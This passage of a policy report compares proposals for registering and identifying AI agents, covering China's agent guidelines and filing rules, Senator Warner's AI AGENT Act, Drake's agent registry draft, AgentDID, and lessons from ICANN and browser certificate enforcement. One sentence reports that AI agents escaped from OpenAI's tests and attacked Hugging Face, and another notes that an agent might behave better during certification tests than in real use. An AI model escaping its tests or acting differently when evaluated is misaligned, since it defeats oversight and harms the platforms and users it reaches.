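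The Opinions do not bind companies directly either. In China, "opinions" tell officials which policies to pursue, and agencies generally issue "measures" or "provisions" to impose duties on companies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the state news agency's English announcement, accordingly calls them guidelines. The three bodies use weaker wording for registration platforms, which they want to "explore", than for filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors, which they want to "implement". Even filing, testing and recall depend on existing laws and on regulators first deciding which uses they cover.

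Some secondary accounts claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but the full translation contains no commencement date and no penalties for companies that ignore the Opinions. The industry ministry's explanation of GB/Z 185, a voluntary standard, includes that date, which may have caused the confusion. The explanation announces no new duty.

### The older duty to file

Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public do have a binding duty to register, which predates the agent policy. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and an assessment of its own risks. The agency then has 30 working days to register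 a complete application and publish its number, or to explain why it won't. The agency can warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the failure. If the provider refuses, the agency can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Interim measures of August 2023 extended this duty to generative AI and added a security assessment. A 2024 technical document indicates what the assessment involves. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and another of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values."

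This is formally a filing requirement, but for generative AI it works much like a licence. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, only after receiving approval. A company that is refused cannot offer its service to the public, although it may still build a model for internal use. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total has grown since.

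A public agent that writes text or produces images probably falls under this duty already, but the filing covers the service as a whole. If the purchasing agent's vendor has 10,000 customers, a single entry can cover the software they all use, and that entry won't show which customer's agent booked the lorry. The identity code would identify the agent. But an agent without a code can still do business, so the code lacks the consequence that makes the filing system effective.

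Officials could make an approved filing a condition for receiving a code, and require banks and large platforms to accept only agents with codes. Suspending one account would then stop one agent, and withdrawing a service's filing could stop every agent that depends on the service. No published plan goes this far, but each step would modestly extend something China has already built or announced.

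### Surveillance and control of the market

The code that lets an investigator trace a fraudulent booking would also let the state track legitimate bookings, and a record of what an agent does is largely a record of its owner's life. The Opinions give some grounds for concern about how officials might use such a record, because they call for agents whose behaviour conforms to "mainstream societal values" and encourage publishers and platforms to develop agents for guiding public opinion.

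The Cyberspace Administration cites privacy leaks as one reason for acting, and the Opinions call for research on protecting personal information and for measures against agents that violate privacy. This is a reasonable response to fears about careless vendors and thieves, but it doesn't address fears about the state, because the Opinions place no limit on which authorities may search the registration platforms or for what purpose.

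It is less certain how much the codes would add to existing surveillance. Chinese law already requires many online services to check users' real identities and network operators to assist the police and security services. The authorities can already learn much about the furniture maker by asking its bank and its haulier. A shared code would mainly make it easier to link such records about many people at once.

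The other worry is that whoever issues the codes can decide who does business. A vendor that fails verification loses only a convenience while the codes are optional, but it could lose its market if they become mandatory. Foreign vendors have particular reason to worry. Geopolitechs reads the Opinions as part of a wider effort to avoid depending entirely on foreign technology. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, and takes this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

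Officials reply that the standard will open the market. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the institute that led the drafting, argued in June that common ways to describe and find agents would greatly lower the technical barrier for small companies. This is plausible, because a small haulier in Foshan can't afford to adapt its booking agent to every large platform, and under a common standard it wouldn't have to.

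But Fan also said that the standards set a threshold of capability for entry. A small company would gain from lower technical costs but might still fail to meet that threshold. Large companies helped write the rules, so their products are likely to fit them. For a small vendor, much would depend on how the registrar uses its power to refuse, suspend and revoke. The ministry's explanation lists suspension and revocation among the registrar's functions, but it gives no grounds for either and describes no appeal.

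## The United States proposal for a regulator that registers agent providers

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection regulator, register companies that offer AI agents. Large online platforms would then have to admit those companies' agents. The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. It would register the provider and give it legal duties to its users, whereas Estonia's code belongs to a person and China's to a single agent.

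Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists him as its only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it later that month. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member of Congress must introduce it again.

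The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is 25 pages long, as is the bill in the Senate's record. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill also matches the draft on registration, certification, the agents' duties, deregistration and fines. The draft's deadlines and thresholds are less certain to match the bill's, since Warner may have changed them in July.

### How an agent would get in

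Suppose Denise wants to use a small start-up's agent to buy a dishwasher from a large online shop. The shop has its own shopping assistant, so it has little reason to admit a rival. The bill would give Denise the right to appoint the start-up's agent as her representative, on the same terms as if she were shopping herself. It calls such software a "custodial user agent" and requires her delegation to be express, documented, limited in scope and revocable.

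Under the draft, she has this right only against platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. These could include shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. The draft does not cover tax offices or small retailers, so it wouldn't help an American in Ruth's position file her tax return.

The start-up must then **register** with the FTC before its agent uses the shop's interface. The draft lets the FTC accept a self-attestation, the company's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Even someone who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider and would have to register.

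The draft doesn't clearly say whether an agent may start work before it is evaluated. Read literally, it requires only registration first, so an agent could have access to customers' accounts for almost six months based only on its maker's self-attestation. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that registration should keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", which harvested Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Relying on a self-attestation fits this purpose poorly, because the maker of such an app would presumably be willing to sign one. The FTC could reduce the risk by letting new agents view and prepare, but not buy, until someone has evaluated them.

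Certification is optional. The FTC may recognise independent certifiers, which publish standards at least as strict as the draft bill's duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so if the FTC brings a case against the agent's provider, it must produce evidence that the agent didn't meet its duties. The draft excludes any certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue.

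The agent's duties resemble those of a lawyer or a financial adviser. It must protect Denise's data, follow her directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may not benefit itself at her expense or use her data for advertising. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request, unless she has told it to delete them. It may pass the authority she gave it to another company's agent only with her specific permission, and that agent then owes her the same duties. The start-up can't remove any of these duties in its terms of service.

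### Limits that the platform sets

The shop would have to admit the agent, but it could set usage limits. It could decide how often agents can make requests, and charge for or cap requests above that rate. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The shop would have to publish its limits, give notice of changes, and keep limits and fees in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A provider that thinks a limit is unreasonable could ask the FTC to review it.

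The draft would also let the FTC decide how much access an agent has in particular commercial settings, based on the risks to privacy, money and personal safety. For example, the FTC might let agents compare loans but not sign loan agreements.

The draft has a separate procedure for security, in which the shop writes privacy and security standards for agents and files them with the FTC, which publishes them. If the start-up's agent fails the standards, the shop may block it, but must report the reason to the FTC and explain it to the start-up. The start-up has 14 days to fix the fault, and the shop may block the agent until the fault is fixed. The start-up can appeal, and the FTC may restore access if the shop's decision was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the shop gave.

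This is a sensible way to handle a dispute in which either side may be right. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A shop that blocked a rival's agent in early November could lose the appeal in January, after keeping the agent out for the whole Christmas season. The FTC could reduce that risk by setting a short deadline, or by allowing the agent temporary access under a low spending limit.

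### Deregistration and fines

The FTC can deregister a provider if the provider or its agent violates the duties. The draft is unclear about how many violations this takes, so a start-up can't tell whether one mistake by its agent could end its business. One clause allows deregistration if an agent "has violated the duties", which might mean once. Another attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a pattern or practice, and Warner's office refers to repeat violations.

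The penalty's effect also depends on the platforms. A deregistered provider may not use their interfaces, but the draft permits platforms to refuse its agents without requiring them to. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the FTC could remove violators from its list but couldn't bar platforms from using them. Most large platforms would probably still refuse a company that the FTC had removed, especially if they had their own assistant to promote.

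The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, so fines could be large. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation. If an agent leaked the data of 10,000 people, the theoretical maximum would be about $531 million. Courts consider a company's ability to pay and usually impose far less, and the FTC can seek these penalties only if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. Even so, counting violations per user makes it worthwhile to pursue a fault that costs each customer only a few dollars.

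### Why register providers at all?

In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the Office of Senator Mark Warner warns of a market dominated by a few major companies and expects the bill to let start-ups compete with them on equal terms. Without a right of access, the online shop could block every agent except its own. The bill forbids this, and also forbids the shop from giving its own assistant a better interface than it gives others.

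In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) compares the proposed duty of access to earlier rules for telephones. The American telecoms regulator's Carterfone decision of 1968 required telephone monopolies to let customers attach other companies' devices to the network, and later rules let people keep their numbers when they switched companies. Both helped competition. But a telephone company could check fairly easily whether a device harmed its network, while a shop has to worry about software that spends its customers' money. Goodman also observes that the European Union has found it hard to enforce a similar duty against Meta and Apple.

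A right of access makes some registration necessary. If the shop must admit software from outside providers, someone has to decide which providers qualify, and the shop shouldn't decide alone because it competes with them. This conflict of interest is the strongest reason for giving the job to a regulator, but it doesn't apply to Estonia's tax board, which doesn't sell a competitor to Ruth's agent.

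The other main argument for the proposal is the duty of loyalty. Denise's agent may have access to her email, shopping accounts and credit card, and she can't easily tell whether it chose a dishwasher because it suited her or because the seller paid a commission. Goodman uses the term "double agent" for an assistant that secretly serves the platform. The duties apply to both the shop's own assistant and the start-up's. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. Warner's office would still allow commissions, provided the agent doesn't put them ahead of the user's interests.

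Warner's office wants a registry that is "swift enough to approve innovative user services" and can stop harmful products quickly, and it expects private certifiers to speed up the vetting. The FTC has little more than a thousand employees for all its work, from mergers to telephone scams, so it could not closely examine hundreds of agents and re-examine them after each change of model.

Other bills in Congress take the same approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 2657* (2025) would require large social networks to open an interface to child-safety software from makers registered with the FTC, so that a parent could delegate control of a child's account to the software. Warner has promoted a version of the idea for social media since 2019. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), has a Republican and a Democratic co-sponsor.

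None of these earlier versions for social media became law. Large platforms have also fought a related bill that would stop them discriminating between their own and outside services, and its previous versions died amid strong industry opposition, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). When Warner introduced his package of AI bills in July, his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) included several supporters' statements for his bills on data centres, retraining and doctoral students, but none for the AI AGENT Act.

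### Who pays for the wrong dishwasher?

The bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform and the agent's provider could each argue that another should pay. The bill also doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

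To address this, the draft would set up a working group of the FTC and eight other agencies and officials, including the Treasury and the Attorney General, to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. This is a weak measure because the group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but doesn't mention users. Its proposals would also need further rules or laws to take effect.

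The design still makes the problem easier than it is in Estonia. The register identifies a company that owed Denise a duty of care, and the agent's records should show what it did. If she told it to spend no more than $600 and it spent $900, the FTC would have a plausible case against the start-up. But a fine wouldn't return her $300, and the draft lets her complain to the FTC without giving her an express right to sue.

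### Can anyone check that an agent is loyal?

Goodman's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. She argues that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted as it did, and that when several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Even a well-meaning provider may not be able to control its agent completely.

Loyalty is also difficult because the agent has to work out what its user wants. Denise may care about price, noise, energy use and whether the machine matches her kitchen, and she may not know how she ranks them. If the agent picks a quiet model that costs $80 more and pays a commission, it may have misjudged her taste or chosen the model for the commission. Goodman points out that these will be hard to tell apart.

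This objection is less damaging to the duty to keep records than to the duty of loyalty. The draft requires records of an agent's actions, and software can record that it compared nine dishwashers and bought the fourth without explaining why. Such records can prove disloyalty only across many purchases. A certifier could give the agent 1,000 shopping tasks, with commissions attached to randomly chosen products, and count how often it picks them. If it picks a product markedly more often when a commission is attached, the certifier can conclude that it is biased without having to read its reasoning. The test would have to resemble real shopping closely enough that the agent doesn't behave better during the test than it otherwise would.

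Goodman answers her own objection by arguing that a law can force the technology to improve if the institutions behind it are capable enough. Companies have little reason to pay for better auditing while nobody demands it. The draft also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, 180 days to identify or develop ways to prove delegation, check registration and communicate revocation.

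That timetable looks too tight. Platforms would have to give competing providers full documentation of their interfaces within 120 days of the law's enactment, two months before NIST's deadline. The shop might have to build and document an interface, then rebuild it to fit the standards. The Act would also take effect after a year even if the FTC hadn't finished its rules. Longer deadlines would fix this without changing the design.

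A larger gap involves agents that never use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's own browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user, as Ruth's agent did when it had her password. When Warner presented the bill, he cited a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers were agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests, and no customer had sent them to shop, so the attack is a good argument for security standards but a poor one for this register.

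### What happened to certifiers of children's privacy

The bill relies heavily on certifiers, which have a long track record in the United States. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts what websites and apps may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also lets industry groups run **safe harbor** programmes, in which a private body checks companies against its own guidelines. The law treats a company as compliant if it follows guidelines that the FTC has approved.

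The formal requirements for approval are fairly demanding. An applicant submits its guidelines and a plan for enforcing them. The FTC publishes the guidelines for public comment and must decide within 180 days. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule does. The programme must review every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The FTC approved the first programme in 2001, and six were operating in 2025.

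Membership in an approved programme can protect a company from penalties. In 2016 New York's attorney general settled with four companies over tracking technology on children's websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid $835,000 between them, but Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to an approved programme. Such protection is fair if the programme has checked its members properly, since a company that submits to inspection should get something in return.

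But the programmes did not always carry out the checks they promised. Chan and colleagues used TRUSTe's poor record as a privacy certifier as a warning, and TRUSTe also ran an approved children's programme. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised across its privacy seals between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed to report in more detail on its children's programme. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 over the children's programme, after the state's attorney general found that, for some customers, its scans for tracking technology left out most or all of the pages meant for children.

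TRUSTe kept its approval throughout. Certifiers are paid by the companies they check, and a strict one risks losing customers to a lenient one. The AI AGENT Act's independence rule wouldn't remove this incentive. It excludes a certifier that depends on one large customer, but a certifier with 200 small customers has the same reason to please them.

Outsiders also found it hard to tell who was a member. The FTC alleged in 2020 that the online game maker Miniclip had claimed for about four years to belong to a programme that had ended the company's membership in 2015. A public list of members would have let anyone check the claim.

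Independent testing also gave little reason for confidence in the certificates. For *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 free children's Android apps and recorded what data the apps sent. They found that many were potentially breaking the law, and saw no clear sign that certification had raised privacy standards.

Only one programme, Aristotle International, had lost its place on the FTC's list by 2021, two decades after the first approval. The FTC had approved it in 2012. Early in 2021 the FTC's staff warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members well enough. Aristotle withdrew before the commissioners voted on whether to revoke its approval, and the FTC took it off the list that August. Its members immediately lost the protection of the safe harbor but still had to obey the law.

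The Aristotle case shows that the FTC can remove a weak certifier, and that a warning may be enough. It also suggests that the FTC may be slow to notice one, since Aristotle had been certifying companies for nine years. Outsiders could not easily have judged Aristotle's work, because programmes sent their annual reports to the FTC and did not have to publish a list of members. In 2025 the FTC changed its rule to require public lists and fuller reports on complaints and discipline.

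This record doesn't show that the FTC would do better alone. The FTC has brought only a few dozen children's privacy cases since 2000, so even a careless certifier may check companies the FTC would never have reached. The AI AGENT Act also gives certified providers less protection than the children's law does, because the FTC can rebut the presumption with evidence. If a certified agent favours sellers that pay commissions, the FTC can still act against its provider.

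To rebut the presumption, though, the FTC has to learn that something is wrong. Agents are harder to monitor than websites because an agent may go through several new models between annual reviews, each of which could shop differently from the one the certifier tested. The draft requires only "periodic" assessments. It also has no equivalent of the public member lists and annual reports that the FTC now requires for children's privacy, and no procedure for withdrawing a certifier's recognition.

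The FTC could do most of this through its own rules. It could require a new assessment whenever a provider changes the underlying model, and publish which agents each certifier has passed or failed. It could also send test shoppers to a random sample of certified agents each year, and drop certifiers whose agents do badly. Certifiers would have a reason to be strict, because a lenient one could lose its whole business.

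## An internet-style registry run by technical bodies

No government runs the worldwide registry that records who holds internet names such as example.com, and engineers could copy its structure for AI agents. One body would set policy, an operator would keep the database, and competing companies would check applicants. Anyone dealing with an agent could then verify its signature without asking a government. Christopher Drake, who runs the identity company 1id.com, has drafted a detailed design, but the internet's main standards body has not adopted it.

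Suppose Omar's bicycle shop in Leeds has an agent that orders parts from a wholesaler in Taiwan. The Estonian, Chinese and American plans each start from one country's institutions, so none would help much here. The wholesaler mainly wants to know that the agent placing today's order is the same one that placed the last three, which Omar paid for.

### Borrowing from domain names

If Omar wants a .com domain name, he buys it from a registrar such as GoDaddy. The registrar enters the name in a database kept by Verisign, the registry operator for .com. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, sets policy and accredits the registrars. Omar can move his name to a cheaper registrar. Nobody else can hold the same name, because there is only one database for .com.

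The domain name system has handled hundreds of millions of names in almost every country, and fees for the names pay for it. It also divides power by giving different jobs to different organizations and letting registrars compete. Without that separation, a company that sold agents and kept the only registry could refuse to enrol its rivals' agents. Warner's bill deals with a similar conflict of interest by giving the register to a regulator.

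*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a counterpart for each role in the domain name system. A Governance Authority would take ICANN's place, a single Registry Operator would keep the database, and accredited registrars would enrol agents and issue their credentials.

Unlike domain names, Drake's identifiers never expire and never pass to anyone else. If Omar stops paying for his domain name, a stranger can buy it and start receiving his email. The identifiers look like id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, with 20 consonants that the operator draws at random. Without vowels they can't spell words, and the operator discards draws with striking patterns. Otherwise, speculators could enrol thousands of agents for free and keep the attractive identifiers to sell.

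Registrars could still sell readable nicknames, such as "crusty". If someone won a dispute over a nickname, the registry would permanently retire it rather than give it to the winner. This would remove most of the profit from registering other people's trademarks.

### How Omar's agent would place an order

**Enrolment** starts with a security chip in Omar's computer. The chip holds a key that its manufacturer has certified, and the registrar checks the certificate against a list of accepted manufacturers. The registrar then sends the chip a secret that only this chip can decrypt. The chip uses the secret to prove that it has created a second key, for signing, which never leaves the chip. Finally, the registrar sends a fingerprint of the certified key to the Registry Operator, which issues an identifier if no other agent has used that chip.

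The fingerprint defends against Sybil attacks, in which one person pretends to be many. A fraudster who wants 1,000 well-anchored agents needs 1,000 chips or security keys, and at about $50 per key, the keys would cost about $50,000.

But many agents don't run on a customer's own computer. A provider that hosts agents for 10,000 shops would need 10,000 physical keys to give each agent a top-tier identity. It would more likely use virtual chips, which its cloud company can create at will. Drake puts these in a lower tier and doesn't claim they are scarce. In the lowest tier, an agent needs only a software key, so a fraudster can create as many identities as the registrars' enrolment limits allow.

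Omar's agent asks the registrar for a **credential**, an access token to use with the wholesaler. The registrar sends a random challenge, and the agent signs it with the key in the chip. The registrar then issues a signed token that contains the agent's identifier, its tier, the intended recipient and the matching public key. Drake suggests making tokens valid for about five minutes.

To verify the agent, the wholesaler looks up its identifier in the registry to find which registrar currently serves it. The wholesaler fetches that registrar's public key and uses it to check the token. It then checks that the agent signed the order within roughly the last minute with the key named in the token, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the chip.

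The wholesaler now knows that this is the same agent as last time. It doesn't know who Omar is, because Drake keeps the operator's contact details out of the registry. Registrars may collect those details but don't have to, and an agent may enrol without a human operator. As with the Chinese codes, the wholesaler also can't tell whether Omar authorised a £900 order. To check, it would need a separate delegation that it could read.

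This is a serious gap in a registry meant to help people hold someone responsible. If the agent orders 400 wheels instead of 40 and nobody pays, the wholesaler has a permanent identifier for the agent but may have nobody to sue. If a rule required registrars to verify and hold a legal person's name, they could act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested and fill most of the gap.

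### An identity that nobody can revoke

Only Omar can end his agent's identity, or cancel a lost computer's key if he has already enrolled a backup. Drake gives no registrar, operator or governing body the power to revoke an agent's identity. If Omar's only enrolled computer is stolen, the thief can keep using the agent's identity, and Omar can't ask the registry to block it.

The Governance Authority could withdraw a registrar's accreditation, and relying parties would then have to reject that registrar's tokens. But this would affect every agent the registrar serves, including those that had done nothing wrong. An agent could move to another registrar by signing a request, which the old registrar normally couldn't veto. A court could therefore shut down a registrar, but the system would give it no way to order the removal of one fraudulent agent.

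Drake's April version explained this choice by calling the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department." Relying parties and reputation services would judge how agents behave. An agent could never get rid of its identifier, so a bad reputation would stay with it permanently.

The weakness of permanent identifiers is that the person behind an agent can get a new one. A fraudster whose agent has a bad reputation can buy another security key for $50, or enrol a software key. The wholesaler could refuse agents without a history, but that would also exclude Omar on his first day. Permanent identifiers are therefore much better for proving a good record than for preventing escape from a bad one.

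Drake has good reason to fear a central power to revoke, since a government could use it to silence a critic's agent. But the registry could have a narrower power, such as suspending a key for 72 hours after a credible report of theft, with a quick appeal. That would protect Omar without letting anyone erase his agent's history.

### From several registries to one

Drake's design still has the three tiers it had in spring, but the middle tier has changed the most. The April version allowed several Registry Operators, with separate sections of the registry for uses such as government systems and connected devices. A company could also run its own section and act as both operator and registrar. The May version still had several operators.

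The October version has one operator and one worldwide database. With several databases, the same chip could get an identity from each, so a fraudster with 1,000 chips might register 5,000 agents across five of them. Under the April version, registries would share fingerprints to prevent this, but some companies running their own sections didn't have to take part.

The change makes the count of chips more reliable but also gives the operator much more power. Drake's remedy is escrow, in which a protected copy of the data lets another organisation take over. Escrow helps if the operator goes bankrupt or the Governance Authority replaces it, but not if a relying party distrusts an operator that the authority is satisfied with.

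He also replaced OpenID Connect sign-in tokens with access tokens tied to the agent's key, and adopted the protocols that domain registries already use for updates and lookups. The April version was meant to become an internet standard, but the October version is meant only for experimental status.

### What the standards bodies have done

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft to it, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Drake's is an individual submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. His company acts as a registrar, and he runs the test registry and both services listed as relying parties. The test registry can enrol agents and check fingerprints, but it can't yet carry out the draft's other operations on identities. The Governance Authority doesn't exist yet. Drake's work shows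 that one determined engineer can build much of the system, but not that competing registrars or independent relying parties want it.

The IETF is nevertheless working on the problem. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at its November meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The topic came up in two existing groups and in an exploratory session on delegation and tracing. A rival draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Parecki, 2026), with co-authors at companies including OpenAI, would apply existing standards instead of creating new protocols. If that approach succeeds, agents might get good credentials without a worldwide registry.

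NIST, the US standards institute, is also building on existing standards. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, promotes industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes building example systems from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. The project would start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, and the Taiwanese wholesaler would have to treat Omar's agent as one of these.

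The paper received more than 600 formal responses, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo, still described the demonstration project as planned.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It says consumers' agents are harder to handle because businesses have little control over them. It also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. That is a problem for any registry that expects small businesses, such as bicycle shops, to manage backup keys.

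In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Such guidance can help companies secure their own agents soon. But NIST's guides are generally voluntary for private companies, and the concept paper doesn't propose a public register.

### Doing without a central registry

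One way to avoid giving a single operator too much power is to have no operator. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) puts agents' identifiers on a blockchain, which no single organisation runs. Without needing anyone's approval, Omar would create two pairs of keys, one for managing the identity and one for the agent's daily use, and publish the public keys on the blockchain.

Independent issuers would then sign credentials describing the agent. An issuer might test whether the agent can use the tools it lists, or look for a hidden watermark in its text to confirm which model it runs on. The wholesaler would send the agent a random number, which the agent would sign along with its credentials. The wholesaler would then look up the agent's public key, check the signatures and confirm that it trusts the issuers.

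Xu and colleagues add a check of the agent's current state. The wholesaler's agent sets a small task, such as summarising a text and looking up the date, to see whether the other agent is working. The two agents can also compare a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of their conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one agent has lost part of the conversation, such as the change from 400 wheels to 40.

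In tests on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds, and the researchers estimated that it would cost $0.88 on the real network. A full check of identity and state took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once. That is fast enough for a yearly contract but slow for an agent requesting prices from 200 suppliers. The wholesaler could skip the test task for small requests, which would roughly halve the time.

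The low price helps both Omar and fraudsters. A thousand identifiers would cost $880, compared with $50,000 for a thousand security keys, so the wholesaler can't infer much from an agent having an identifier.

The wholesaler still has to trust the issuers, although the paper's title describes the system as "trustless". The security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, which an institution would have to ensure. Someone must also decide which issuers belong on the wholesaler's list, and a small wholesaler would probably copy a list from a larger company. Removing the registry therefore removes one powerful body but doesn't settle who would check the issuers.

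### What ICANN can make registrars do

Domain names provide more than 25 years of evidence on that question. ICANN enforces its rules mainly through contracts. A registrar must sign ICANN's accreditation agreement to sell names directly in .com and other generic domains. The agreement sets out duties on customer data, backups and abuse. It doesn't cover national domains such as .uk, which have their own arrangements.

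The domain name system has often held inaccurate customer data. In 2010 NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, checked the records for 1,419 domain names for ICANN. Only 23 per cent were fully accurate, meaning that the address was valid, the holder was linked to that address, and the holder confirmed the details when contacted.

ICANN's 2013 agreement required registrars to check the format of contact details and to verify an email address or a phone number. By 2018, ICANN's tests found that nearly all records had a working email address or phone number. But a working email address doesn't prove that the holder's name is real, and ICANN never carried out its planned identity checks. Like the certifiers of children's privacy, strict registrars risk losing customers to lenient ones.

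Agent registrars would face the same pressure. Competition keeps prices down, but only a rule that binds every registrar will keep identity checks strict.

When a registrar breaks its contract, ICANN sends a notice of breach, usually with 21 days to fix the problem, and can then suspend the registrar from taking new business or end its accreditation. This first proved difficult with RegisterFly, whose customers complained in 2006 that they were losing their domain names. ICANN ended RegisterFly's accreditation in 2007, but lacked full copies of the customer records and had to go to court to get them. GoDaddy eventually took over about 850,000 names. ICANN then began to enforce its rule that registrars deposit copies of their data. Drake's escrow for the Registry Operator serves the same purpose.

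The EstDomains case shows a different limit. Security researchers had long complained that criminals used names from this registrar to spread malicious software. When ICANN ended its accreditation in 2008, it cited the company president's conviction for credit card fraud, because the contract gave ICANN clearer grounds to act on the conviction than on the abuse. Another registrar took over about 281,000 names.

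Registrars had no clear contractual duty to act against domain names used for phishing or malicious software until April 2024, when new terms required them to act once they have good evidence. In the first six months, ICANN's investigations led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names. That number is small compared with the number of phishing sites, but it shows that a contract can be effective when it sets out a specific duty.

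Such a duty would have little effect in Drake's system, because registrars there would have no lasting way to suspend an individual agent. He rejects the power over individual names now used in ICANN's contracts and keeps only the power over registrars, which ICANN has been slow to use.

### How browsers punish certificate authorities

Enforcement is much tougher for website certificates. When Omar visits his bank's website, his browser checks a certificate that links the bank's domain name to a public key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on a list that a browser or operating system maker keeps. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists, and removal from them can end an authority's business.

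In June 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the attack that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 internet users, almost all in Iran, until an Iranian user reported a browser warning in late August. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

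DigiNotar's quick removal caused problems because it also issued certificates for the Dutch government, whose online services depended on them. Mozilla at first made an exception for the government's certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. A relying party can remove an issuer quickly only if the issuer's honest customers can switch to another one.

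Browser makers handled Entrust more carefully in 2024. This large American certificate authority had repeatedly broken the industry's rules, though it had not been hacked. It had left about 26,000 faulty certificates in use past the deadline for revoking them, and Google concluded that it had not kept its promises to improve. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November but accept existing ones until they expired, which gave customers months to switch. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

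Entrust's removal is strong evidence that those who rely on credentials can enforce standards without a regulator, even when failures to meet them have caused no known attack. Google can remove an issuer simply because it no longer trusts it, whereas ICANN usually has to show a breach of contract. Google also runs its own certificate authority, which gives it an interest in the outcome.

The method works because a few companies choose for billions of people. A careless registrar would hardly notice if one Taiwanese wholesaler stopped accepting its tokens. A large bank, shop or cloud company would have more influence, and payment networks and web-traffic companies already have their own schemes. An agent registry would probably need some of them to publish shared lists of trusted registrars that small relying parties could adopt.

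Any authority on a browser's list can generally issue a certificate for any website, which is how a small Dutch company could issue one for Google. Drake's design improves on this because the wholesaler accepts a token only from the registrar that the registry lists for that agent, so a break-in at one registrar wouldn't endanger agents at the others.

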